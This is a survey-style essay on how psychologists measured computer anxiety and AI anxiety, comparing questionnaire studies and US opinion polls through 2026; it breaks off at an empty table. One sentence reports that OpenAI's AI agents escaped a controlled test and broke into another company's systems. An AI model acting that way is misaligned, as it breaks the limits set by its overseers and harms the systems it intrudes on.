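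In Hogan's sample, 29 percent of computer users were in the top band for anxiety, compared with 33 percent of non-users. The gap in negative thoughts was far larger, at 11 percent of users and 43 percent of non-users. Neither Hogan's study nor Lee's survey can show whether experience changed anyone.

The evidence on avoidance is also mixed. In Hogan's study, the older women were more technophobic than the men but used computers about as much, which Hogan had not expected. Most of the studies in Powell's review surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether anxiety led people to avoid computers or whether people stayed anxious because they had never used them.

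### The case against the diagnosis

Besides criticising Jay's treatment of student protesters, Sanvitale argues that computerphobia research grew out of the US government's fear of falling behind. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress passed a law that funded science teaching, standardised tests of skills and attitudes, and educational technology. In 1983, a government report warned that American children were not learning enough about technology, and two years later the Department of Education began to fund Rosen and Weil's programme. Researchers justified their work by saying that anxious people would lose jobs and productivity, which turned a national worry about competition into a duty for each person to fix their own attitude.

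Computer companies also had an interest in this. Powell mentions a 1982 advertisement in which the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation promised "Long lasting relief for Computer Anxiety".

Some of the reluctance was reasonable. By Sanvitale's account, politicians, parents, administrators and computer vendors pushed computers into American schools, and only a minority of teachers supported this. Software that teachers found useful did not appear until around the first half of the 1980s, so a teacher who saw no use for a classroom computer in 1978 was probably right.

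The questionnaires could still classify such people as having a problem. Sanvitale quotes one statement that researchers used as a sign of a negative attitude to computers: "In the future, power will be concentrated in the hands of the technology elite". Someone with no fear of computers could agree with this because of their view about who will control the technology.

The best reply is that many people's distress was real, regardless of who funded the research or why. People who scored high on Glass and Knight's questionnaire were more anxious during a simple task weeks later. In earlier research by the same group, 50 percent of undergraduates and 78 percent of adult-education students expressed interest in a workshop to reduce computer anxiety. Telling these people that their unease was a legitimate political position would not have helped them use a computer at work.

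People interested in a workshop did not always attend. Rosen admitted in his final report on the programme that students "did not flock in droves" to its offices, and that persuading people that it was useful had taken much more effort than expected.

Sanvitale also claims that the researchers never considered whether bad design caused the anxiety, but by 1990 some had. Powell's review includes a study from that year by Igbaria and Chakrabarti, who found that part-time business students were less anxious when they had better computer systems and more support from management. It also includes an article in which Appelbaum and Primmer recommended better system design to reduce anxiety. Both papers support Bauer's view that the machines were part of the problem.

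The objection therefore weakens the measures of attitudes more than the measures of anxiety. Training or therapy might help a student who cannot think clearly after an error message, but a student who merely expects computers to concentrate power in a few hands has no such difficulty.

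## Questionnaires that measure anxiety about AI

Psychologists began using questionnaires to measure unease about computers in the 1980s, and researchers later did the same for AI. The most widely used AI questionnaire is the AI Anxiety Scale, which Y.-Y. Wang and Y.-S. Wang published in 2019 after testing it in Taiwan. Other researchers have since translated it into Turkish, Persian, Italian, German and other languages.

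### The AI Anxiety Scale

Wang and Wang's scale has 21 statements, divided into four parts. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals range from 21 to 147. One statement, about becoming dependent on AI and losing some ability to reason, closely resembles one in the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale.

| Part | Statements | Possible score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
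| Learning | 8 | 8–56 | "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious" |
| Job replacement | 6 | 6–42 | "I am afraid that AI techniques/products will replace someone's job" |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | 4–28 | Being afraid that AI could get out of control and malfunction |
| AI configuration (humanlike AI) | 3 | 3–21 | Finding humanlike robots intimidating |

The English wording of the first two examples comes from *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*. The other two paraphrase the German version in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025). The names of the parts can be misleading. For example, only two of the six job-replacement statements in the German version mention jobs. Another is about AI replacing people, and the rest are about dependence, laziness and weaker reasoning.

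Two people can get the same total for different reasons. Imagine a retired teacher who dreads learning to use AI but expects it to do little harm. She gives 7 to the eight learning statements, 5 to the three about humanlike robots and 1 to everything else, for a total of 81. A programmer who uses AI all day but fears job losses, misuse and loss of control gives 1 to the learning and robot statements and 7 to the other ten, which also adds up to 81. Lessons in using AI might help the teacher, but probably not the programmer, who already knows how to use it.

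The wording also doesn't clearly separate feelings from beliefs. In English, "I am afraid that" can express fear or just an unwelcome expectation, as in "I'm afraid that it's going to rain". The German version uses *Ich habe Angst*, which more clearly means fear. Someone who calmly expects AI to eliminate many jobs might therefore agree with the statement in English but disagree in German.

Wang and Wang defined AI anxiety as a fear that inhibits people from interacting with AI, but their results did not fit this definition well. *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse* (Lemay, Basnet and Doleck, 2020) reports that the correlation between AI anxiety and people's intentions was only 0.19, and that anxiety seemed to motivate some people to learn about AI.

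### What "sociotechnical blindness" was supposed to mean

In *AI Anxiety*, a 2017 article, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued that much anxiety about AI is overblown and has three sources: leaving humans out of the picture when thinking about AI programs, which they named "sociotechnical blindness"; confusing a program's autonomy with a person's; and misunderstanding how technology develops.

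Johnson and Verdicchio pointed out that a program does nothing of importance until it runs on a machine that people use for some purpose, such as controlling a furnace, steering a plane or buying shares. Someone who imagines a trading program wrecking the stock market by itself has forgotten the programmers who wrote it, the bank that switched it on and the regulators who allowed it. Johnson and Verdicchio still thought there were good reasons to worry about AI, but not the ones alarmists gave.

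Their argument is a useful reminder that people choose to build and deploy AI and could choose differently, but it doesn't show that people will stay in control. People also design and run nuclear reactors, and some reactors have melted down. A person might even fear losing control of AI because they have thought carefully about the companies that build it and don't trust them.

The AI Anxiety Scale does not measure the mistake that Johnson and Verdicchio described. The four statements under this heading are about fears that AI will be open to misuse, cause various problems, get out of control, or lead to robots acting independently. Only people can misuse AI, so someone who worries about misuse has not forgotten them. Someone who fears independent robots may also be aware of who is building them. A high score shows that someone fears several harms, but not whether they have overlooked the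 people involved.

Later researchers have interpreted this part of the scale in different ways. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes it as an inability to understand AI's inner workings. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, describes it as anxiety about perceived risks. Lemay and colleagues renamed it "socio-technical illiteracy", which they considered more neutral.

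*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) almost reverses the meaning of "sociotechnical blindness". Its example of a statement about this is "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI". Someone who agrees with this thinks other people are blind to the dangers.

Like "phobia", the words "blindness" and "illiteracy" imply that the fear is mistaken.

### Two other scales

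Schepman and Rodway's General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (2020) measures approval as well as unease. According to *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, it has 12 positive statements, eight negative ones and one that checks whether people are paying attention. Researchers score the positive and negative statements separately, so they can identify people who are both enthusiastic and worried, like some of Lee's respondents in 1963. The negative statements still mix opinions with feelings, and one describes shivering with discomfort at the thought of future uses of AI.

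Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, gave the positive statements and the AI Anxiety Scale to 335 adults in Italy. Anxious people tended to be less enthusiastic about AI (r = −0.43), but the two measures shared only 18 percent of their variance, so low enthusiasm is a poor guide to how anxious someone is.

Odai Khasawneh's 2018 technophobia scale measures fear of technology in general. Its parts include "technoparanoia", the suspicion that technology serves to monitor or control people, and "cybernetic revolt", the fear that machines will turn against humans. Both are also common worries about AI, so the scale's total score will correlate somewhat with measures of concern about AI simply because they include the same worries. Comparing each part separately with concern about AI is a fairer test.

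### How anxious Germans were in 2025

Hajek and colleagues gave the AI Anxiety Scale to 3,270 German adults aged 18 to 74 in January 2025. A market research company recruited them online and filled quotas for age, sex and region, so the sample resembled the population in those respects, but it was not a probability sample. Only about 11 percent of the people invited completed the survey, and Hajek and colleagues suspect that the sample underrepresented people who fear new technology.

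The average total was 69.6, or about 3.3 per statement, slightly on the "disagree" side of neutral. A tenth of respondents scored 22 or less, which means they strongly disagreed with nearly every statement, and another tenth scored 112 or more. There is no agreed score above which AI anxiety counts as a problem, so the results don't show how many Germans have anything like a phobia. Wang and Wang's Taiwanese respondents averaged 91.4, but about 90 percent of them were aged 16 to 40, so the two averages are not a fair comparison of the countries.

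People with little education and divorced people had the highest averages, both 76.9, followed by widowed people (76.7) and retired people (75.0). Women averaged 73.6 and men 65.5.

People aged 60 and over had the highest average score of any age group, at 72.6, as the technophobia version of the general-fear hypothesis predicts. But adults under 30 averaged 70.1, more than people in their thirties or forties. The oldest group averaged about six points more than the least anxious group, which is a small difference given that the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically are from the average, was 33.

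The hypothesis also predicts that if people fear AI itself, all their answers should form one factor. Hajek and colleagues compared a one-factor model with Wang and Wang's four-factor model, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually look for at least 0.9. The four-factor model scored 0.96, but the one-factor model fit the answers poorly, scoring 0.67.

Even so, the four parts were closely related. Job replacement and sociotechnical blindness had a correlation of 0.86, which means they shared 74 percent of their variance. Anxiety about learning to use AI was less closely related to the other parts, sharing between 32 and 45 percent of its variance with each. Germans who were afraid of one effect of AI were usually afraid of others too, which is strong evidence for a general fear of AI, but not for a general fear of technology.

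The scale may exaggerate how closely these fears are related, because agreeing with any item counts as anxiety and some people agree with almost anything. The correlation between the same two parts was weaker, at 0.59, among the 65 American computer science students whom Lemay and colleagues surveyed.

### Are anxious people more anxious about AI?

Hajek and colleagues also measured symptoms of anxiety and depression. Lemay and colleagues measured attitudes that discourage people from adopting technology in general ("reluctance about technology" in the table).

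| Part of the AI Anxiety Scale | Compared with | Study | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Symptoms of anxiety | Hajek and colleagues | 0.34 | 12% |
| Total | Symptoms of depression | Hajek and colleagues | 0.32 | 10% |
| Learning | Reluctance about technology | Lemay and colleagues | 0.43 | 18% |
| Job replacement | Reluctance about technology | Lemay and colleagues | 0.41 | 17% |
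| Sociotechnical blindness | Reluctance about technology | Lemay and colleagues | 0.32 | 10% |
| Humanlike AI | Reluctance about technology | Lemay and colleagues | 0.27 | 7% |

The German results give the fearful-temperament version limited support. Anxious people tended to be more anxious about AI, but the correlation was only 0.34, far below the 0.7 needed for temperament to explain most of the differences in AI anxiety. Correcting for the questionnaires' imprecision raises it only to about 0.36. However, Hajek and colleagues measured current symptoms rather than lifelong temperament, and worrying about AI might itself make some people anxious.

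Other worries can be much more closely tied to general anxiety than AI anxiety is. Hajek and colleagues cite earlier studies in which anxiety symptoms had a correlation of 0.64 with fear of war and 0.76 with anxiety about the coronavirus pandemic. The correlation with climate anxiety was 0.31, closer to the one for AI anxiety.

A 2025 Turkish study, *Psychometric properties and Turkish adaptation of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, found an even weaker link. Scores on a four-item measure of favourable attitudes to AI had a correlation of −0.23 with anxiety, so the two shared about 5 percent of their variance. Attitudes to AI correlated more strongly with attitudes to the internet (0.41, or 17 percent of the variance), which suggests that people's views of different technologies are partly connected. Neither figure is a direct test of AI anxiety, because people can dislike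 AI without fearing it.

In Lemay and colleagues' study, reluctance about technology correlated most strongly with anxiety about learning to use AI (0.43) and least strongly with unease about humanlike robots (0.27). That would make sense if technophobia mainly affected how people feel about using AI. But the study had only 65 students, 57 of them men, and the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 and the second anywhere from almost zero to 0.5. The differences between the parts of the questionnaire may be due to chance.

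Lemay and colleagues also found that students with more positive attitudes to technology scored slightly higher on sociotechnical blindness. They argued that this counted against Johnson and Verdicchio's view that a clearer understanding of AI would calm people. Their survey can't settle the point, because they measured attitudes only once and didn't teach the students anything about AI.

### Technophobia and fear of an AI revolt in Türkiye

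Uğur and Dursun measured technophobia separately from several worries about AI. Between July and October 2024 they surveyed 1,151 adults in Türkiye, using mailing lists, social media and printed questionnaires. Respondents rated 63 statements from 1 to 5. Uğur and Dursun had adapted many of these from earlier scales, including Wang and Wang's and Khasawneh's.

The answers formed nine factors. These five are the most relevant to the general-fear hypothesis:

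| Factor | Example statement | Average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Technophobia | "I avoid new technologies whenever possible" | 2.86 |
| Technoparanoia | "AI is being secretly used to monitor society" | 3.39 |
| Fear of AI revolt | "AI may one day act against human control" | 3.03 |
| Fear of job replacement | "AI technologies will lead to widespread job losses" | 2.88 |
| General AI anxiety | "I feel uneasy about the increasing role of AI in daily life" | 3.70 |

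Technophobia and fear of AI revolt were separate factors, so avoiding new gadgets and expecting AI to escape human control reflected at least partly different attitudes. The average respondent was uneasy about AI but slightly disagreed with the technophobic statements.

Technophobia and technoparanoia had a correlation of 0.37, which means they shared about 14 percent of their variance. If scores on both follow a bell curve, about 62 percent of people with above-average technophobia would also have above-average technoparanoia, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated and about 75 percent if the correlation were 0.7. Correcting for imprecise questions raises the correlation only to about 0.42.

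Fear of job replacement and fear of AI revolt had a correlation of 0.42, which means they shared 17 percent of their variance. This is much weaker than the correlation of 0.86 between the closest German measures, possibly because the Turkish examples are predictions, while most of the German statements begin with "I am afraid". Fearful people may agree with many statements about being afraid, even if they don't think the harms are equally likely. The countries and samples also differed, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

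The correlation between technophobia and fear of AI revolt would be the most useful test of the hypothesis, but the article does not report it. The published text has the placeholder "Table X (to be inserted)" where the full set of correlations should be. Uğur and Dursun list the strongest and the moderate correlations, down to 0.36, and the list does not include technophobia's correlation with either fear of revolt or general AI anxiety. Both correlations are therefore probably below 0.36, which would mean that technophobia shares less than 13 percent of its variance with each.

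The study's sample was not random, so the averages can't show how anxious Turkish adults are. Uğur and Dursun credit 34 of their statements to Wang and Wang's scale, which has only 21. They must have added statements or used some more than once, but they don't explain which. Repeated statements would inflate the correlations between factors that contain them. One test of whether the answers suited factor analysis has the degrees of freedom for 20 statements, though the survey had 63.

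The regression results are also inconsistent. Uğur and Dursun predicted general AI anxiety from five facts about each person, such as age and gender, and then added five attitudes. They report R², the share of the variance that the predictors account for, and F, which compares that share with the variance left over. For *n* people and *k* predictors, the two are related by a formula:

F = (R² / k) / ((1 − R²) / (n − k − 1))

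The regression is unreliable because its reported F values do not match its R² values. With all ten predictors, the R² of 0.512 implies an F of about 120, but the article reports 45.97. For the five personal facts alone, the R² of 0.083 implies an F of 20.7, not the reported 9.41. The F for the improvement from adding the attitudes should be about 200, not 306.84. If 45.97 is correct, the ten predictors account for about 29 percent of the variance instead of 51 percent. The regression also did not include technophobia.

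### Do people who are anxious about AI avoid it?

In Türkiye, people who used AI were more anxious about it than people who did not. Users averaged 3.82 on general AI anxiety and non-users 3.60. The gap is small, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, based on the averages and spreads that Uğur and Dursun report. Users also scored higher on technoparanoia, but the two groups did not differ significantly on technophobia or on discomfort with interacting with AI.

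Non-users were not more anxious than users, although they should have been if AI anxiety worked like a phobia. The age results did not fit technophobia either, since Uğur and Dursun compared age groups directly and found no significant differences on any of the nine factors.

Russo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Italy. People who used AI more were less anxious (a correlation of −0.35), as were people who felt they knew more about how AI works (−0.38). *The impact of career adapt-abilities on AI anxiety among English majors*, a survey of 444 students, found no clear relationship between AI anxiety and use. Average anxiety was 3.25 among students who used AI daily and 3.14 among those who had never used it, a difference small enough to be chance.

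The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Russo and colleagues used the total score from the AI Anxiety Scale, and eight of its 21 statements are mainly about learning to use AI. People who find that frightening are likely to use AI less, which would produce a negative correlation between anxiety and use even if users and non-users were equally worried about AI's effects. Uğur and Dursun measured discomfort with interacting with AI separately from general AI anxiety, but Russo and colleagues did not report the scale's four parts separately. It is therefore unclear from their results whether heavier users were also less worried about job losses or loss of control.

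## Surveys that asked about AI alongside other fears

The Chapman Survey of American Fears helps test whether people who fear AI are just more fearful in general, because the same respondents also rate dozens of other fears, from burglary to heights. Researchers at Chapman University in California have run it every year since 2014, except 2020. The university's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025) explains that survey firms recruit a probability sample, usually of 1,000 to 1,200 adults. Respondents say they are not afraid, slightly afraid, afraid or very afraid of each item, and the percentages below combine "afraid" and "very afraid".

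### Robots, reptiles and death in 2015

The 2015 survey had 1,541 respondents and several questions about AI and robots. These figures come from Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015).

| Fear | Afraid or very afraid |
|---|---|
| Cyberterrorism | 44.8% |
| Companies tracking personal data | 44.6% |
| Reptiles | 33.0% |
| Robots replacing people in the workforce | 28.9% |
| Heights | 27.4% |
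| Trusting AI to do work | 25.8% |
| Robots that make their own decisions | 23.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 22.2% |
| Dying | 21.9% |
| Technology I don't understand | 19.0% |

The headline of Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) was accurate, but the gap was only two percentage points. In the article, the Chapman sociologist Christopher Bader said that people are most afraid of things they depend on but can't control, and that few people know how the technology they depend on works. His explanation could account for why so many feared data tracking. But "technology I don't understand" was the least feared of the eight technology items, which suggests that lack of understanding wasn't the main cause of these fears.

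Liang and Lee (2017) combined the four questions about robots and AI into one measure, then used a statistical method to group people with similar answers. They classified 44 percent of people as not afraid, 30 percent as slightly afraid, 16.5 percent as afraid and 9.5 percent as very afraid. The last two groups together are the source of the often-repeated finding that about 26 percent of Americans had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI.

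Answers to the four questions formed a single factor, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.85. The general-fear hypothesis predicts this, but the questions were very similar. Two were about machines doing people's work, and none was about hacking, surveillance or weapons.

Liang and Lee also compared this measure with three other fears.

| Fear of robots and AI, compared with fear of: | Correlation | Shared variance |
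|---|---|---|
| Drones | 0.36 | 13% |
| Loneliness | 0.25 | 6% |
| Becoming unemployed | 0.23 | 5% |

They called these links substantial, but all three correlations are far below the 0.7 needed for one fear to explain most of the variance in another. They measured each of the other fears with only one question, which probably lowered the correlations. But even if 40 percent of the variance in the loneliness answers was random noise, the corrected correlation would be only about 0.33. People who choose high numbers for every question, however, would have raised the correlations.

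Fear of loneliness or unemployment is not an ideal measure of a fearful temperament, since a person can have good reasons to worry about either. Fear of heights, needles or reptiles would be a better measure. The survey asked about all three, but Liang and Lee did not report how closely they were related to fear of AI.

Fear of AI was partly distinct from fear of unemployment. Younger people were considerably more afraid of losing their jobs (a correlation with age of −0.33) but very slightly less afraid of robots and AI (0.05). The correlation of 0.05 only very weakly supports the prediction that older people fear AI most. Sex, age, education, income and employment together explained less than 3 percent of the variance in fear of robots and AI.

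How often people watched science fiction and fantasy explained even less of their fear, with a correlation of only 0.06, even though robots are often the villains in science fiction, as Brookings' *Terrifying technology tops list of American fears* pointed out.

### Are technophobes just fearful people?

The sociologist Paul McClure used the same 2015 data for *"You're Fired," Says the Robot* (2018). He told Mills (2017), in *Should We Fear Robots?*, that he counted people as technophobes if they were afraid or very afraid of at least one of five things: the four in Liang and Lee's measure, plus technology they didn't understand. By this definition, 37 percent of Americans were technophobes, although no more than 29 percent had any one of the five fears. Someone who liked technology in general but feared that robots would replace workers still counted as a technophobe.

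McClure found that technophobes had 95 percent greater odds of being unable to stop or control their worrying. The difference in likelihood was smaller. If 20 percent of other people had this problem, for example, about 33 percent of technophobes would. Technophobes were also two to three times more likely to fear unemployment and financial insecurity. Part of that link comes from the definition, because anyone who feared robots taking jobs counted as a technophobe.

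In Baylor University's press release about the study, *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their* (2017), McClure said that technophobes "are not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people". His result for worry doesn't support that statement, because generally fearful people would also have trouble controlling their worrying. A better test would compare technophobes with other people who are equally afraid of unrelated things, such as heights and burglary, to see whether the technophobes still worry more about their jobs.

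McClure did not think that technophobes were being irrational, and the size of the link between technophobia and uncontrollable worry supports that view. Odds 95 percent greater correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.2, so the two shared only about 4 percent of their variance. Most of what distinguished technophobes from other people must have been something other than worry. The link could also run the other way, since fear of losing a job to a machine might itself cause worry.

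His total also reveals something about the technophobia version of the hypothesis. Since 37 percent of people had at least one of the five fears and 19 percent feared technology they didn't understand, the other 18 percent feared only robots or AI. This has two consequences, provided that McClure's and Chapman's percentages are comparable:

- Among people who feared technology they didn't understand, at least 57 percent also feared robots or AI in some form. Among everyone else, the figure was only about 22 percent.
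- About half or more of the people who feared robots or AI (between 49 and 62 percent) did not say they feared technology they didn't understand.

In the 2015 data, people who feared unfamiliar technology were much more likely to fear AI, as the technophobia explanation predicts. The two fears shared somewhere between 9 and 40 percent of their variance when each was treated as a yes-or-no answer, though treating them this way probably understates the link. Many people feared robots or AI without fearing unfamiliar technology, so the data best fit the explanation that technophobia accounts for only part of the concern about AI.

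### Did Americans become more afraid of everything?

In 2015, 29 percent of Americans were afraid of robots replacing people in the workforce. By 2024, 47 percent were afraid of AI doing so. One explanation is that Americans had become more fearful in general. In Chapman University's (2024) summary of the survey's findings, Ed Day, a sociologist there, concluded that "Americans are more afraid of everything", noting that only one fear affected more than half of Americans in 2015, but all of the top ten did by 2018.

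The full lists of fears don't support this. The table combines the 2015 figures with those from Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* and *The Complete List of Fears 2025*.

| Fear | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots (2015) or AI (2024–25) replacing people in the workforce | 28.9% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Civil unrest | 32.0% | 49.2% | 45.3% |
| Global warming | 30.7% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
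| Cyberterrorism | 44.8% | 58.3% | 55.9% |
| Technology I don't understand | 19.0% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| Heights | 27.4% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Flying | 15.2% | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Needles | 18.5% | 14.1% | 18.6% |

Fears about society rose sharply between 2015 and 2024, but fears that can become phobias mostly did not. The surveys in both years asked about ten personal fears in similar words: reptiles, public speaking, heights, insects, enclosed spaces, needles, germs, flying, blood and ghosts. On average, 20.6 percent of people feared each one in 2015 and 20.4 percent in 2024, though fear of heights went up and fear of reptiles went down. A more fearful national temperament therefore can't explain the 18-point rise in fear of AI at work.

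Growing discomfort with unfamiliar technology can't explain the increase either, since it rose by only three points over the same period and another four by 2025. In 2025, 49 percent of people feared AI replacing workers, and only 26 percent feared technology they didn't understand. Even if everyone who feared unfamiliar technology also feared AI replacing workers, almost half the people with the second fear did not have the first.

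These are changes in averages, so they can't show which individuals became more afraid of AI. The most fearful people in 2015 may also have been the most afraid of AI in 2025. But something other than temperament must have changed, and the obvious candidate is AI itself, which many more people had used or read about by 2025.

The survey question also changed, from robots in 2015 to AI later, and the survey firm SSRS replaced GfK, which had run the first three surveys. The wording probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The four questions about robots and AI in 2015 produced figures from 22 to 29 percent, a range of seven points, so switching between such wordings is unlikely to have added 18. The effect of changing firms is harder to estimate, but if SSRS had surveyed more fearful people, it should also have found more fear of needles and flying.

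Some year-to-year changes look suspicious. According to Chapman University's *Fears Compared Wave 11* (2025), fear of being unemployed rose from 30 to 45 percent between 2024 and 2025, and fear of being unable to pay off college debt rose from 22 to 43 percent. A change in the questions or in who answered them seems a more likely explanation than a change in public mood. Fear of AI replacing workers rose by only 2.4 points that year, well within the margin of error.

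### How AI entered the top ten in 2026

In April 2026, 51.9 percent of Americans were afraid of AI harming the political process and 49.7 percent were afraid of it hurting the economy. These ranked third and seventh among all fears, the first time AI had reached the top ten. Chapman's researchers had already asked about AI in 2015, 2024 and 2025, but the questions about politics and the economy were new, and neither was on the 2025 list. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* wrongly reported that 2026 was the first year with questions about AI.

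AI ranked high largely because other fears had become less common. The 2026 figures in the table come from Popular Science and from the rankings in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*.

| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| Loved ones becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | Between 49.7% and 51.9% |
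| Cyberterrorism | 55.9% | 49.7% or less |
| Another world war | 55.3% | About 52% |
| Not having enough money for the future | 52.4% | 49.7% or less |

The margin of error for a change between the two years is about five points, so the first four falls are probably real, but the last two may not be. With the same percentages in 2025, AI harming politics would have ranked 13th and AI hurting the economy about 17th. The differences between neighbouring ranks are also tiny, and Popular Science noted that the order of the fears from third to tenth place is a toss-up.

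The figures don't establish that fear of AI rose while general fearfulness fell, which would be strong evidence that the two are separate. The AI questions about politics and the economy have no figures from before 2026, so nobody knows whether those fears changed. The only AI fear with a figure for 2025 was AI replacing workers. In 2026 it ranked below AI hurting the economy, so it can't have been above 49.7 percent. It therefore barely rose, if at all, and may have fallen along with the other fears.

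The 2026 results show that AI worries can be as common as fears of war or a relative's illness, and that many people worry about what AI will do to institutions, which personal discomfort with machines doesn't easily explain. Other data better show that worry about AI can change independently of related worries. In August 2026, for example, a record 27 percent of workers told Gallup that they feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, while their worries about layoffs and lower pay were largely unchanged, as dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* reported.

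### Why people who use AI fear it less

In the 2026 Chapman survey, 46 percent of people who used AI every week were afraid of it, compared with 55 percent of people who never used it. If fear of AI works like a phobia, users should be less afraid, but several other things could also explain the gap.

David Brancaccio, who covered the survey for Marketplace, suggested that people might come to trust AI as they become familiar with it, or that people who like technology might be both more optimistic and quicker to use it. He couldn't tell which from the data. Education could also explain some of the gap, even if using AI had no effect on anyone's fear. In 2015, people with a degree were less afraid of robots and AI than people without one, and they may also use AI more.

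In a survey of almost 52,000 Americans for the AI company Anthropic, people who used AI at work every day were much less worried about job loss, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. They may have learned what AI can't do, or they may have jobs where AI is more of a help than a threat.

The gap in the Chapman survey is also small, at about nine points. If there were about 400 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Even if the gap is real, knowing whether someone uses AI is little help in guessing whether they fear it. Nearly half of the weekly users were afraid of AI, whereas people with a phobia of flying do not usually fly every week if they can avoid it.

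## What opinion polls show about AI, 2021 to 2026

Chapman's researchers changed their questions about AI too often to show a trend. The Pew Research Center has asked nearly the same question since 2021: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) asked a probability sample of 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with age figures from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

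| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost the whole rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. In 2021, Pew's question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech. Pew later reworded the question, but the 2021 and 2022 results were nearly the same, so the new wording doesn't explain the rise. The most likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about two weeks before the December 2022 survey and which became famous over the following months.

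The national figure for concern has barely changed since 2023 because a 13-point rise among adults under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64.

Expectations of particular harms have also risen, while the general feeling about AI has stayed flat. The share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in Quinnipiac University polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Pew's question can miss changes like these because it measures the balance between excitement and concern, so it doesn't count someone who feels both strongly as either excited or concerned.

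### Which harms people expect

In autumn 2026, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the speed was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast, AP-NORC poll finds*, 8 October 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and its chief executive had called for a slowdown.

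ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed a probability sample of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, with a margin of error of two points. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the percentages who saw a "high risk" of each harm:

| Possible harm | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The elimination of many jobs | 65% |
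| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

At least 40 percent of Americans must therefore have seen a high risk of hacking but not of extinction. Hacking also had the most recent example. OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems.

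A general fear could still produce this ranking, so a better test is whether the same people expect AI to do good in one area and harm in another. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, conducted in February–March and June–July 2026. Of those who answered the first, 93 percent also answered the second. In the first survey, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, and in the second, 69 percent expected a negative effect on privacy. Unless many people changed their minds in between, at least about a quarter of Americans held both views.

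Between the two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who thought AI would be bad for the country stayed at about 40 percent. If a general fear of AI had caused the rise, that share should have risen too. Local worries are a better explanation. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the main ones were electricity costs, water use and noise.

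Many people also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking among 2,051 adults a week earlier. Most Americans evidently have in mind the humans involved in AI, although Johnson and Verdicchio had argued that much anxiety about AI comes from forgetting them.

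### Why polls on extinction disagree

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is more than twice the share in the ABC poll two weeks later who saw a high risk of extinction.

Results from other polls fall between these two or below them. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the results of an online survey of 2,064 adults that Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

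| Poll | Answer counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
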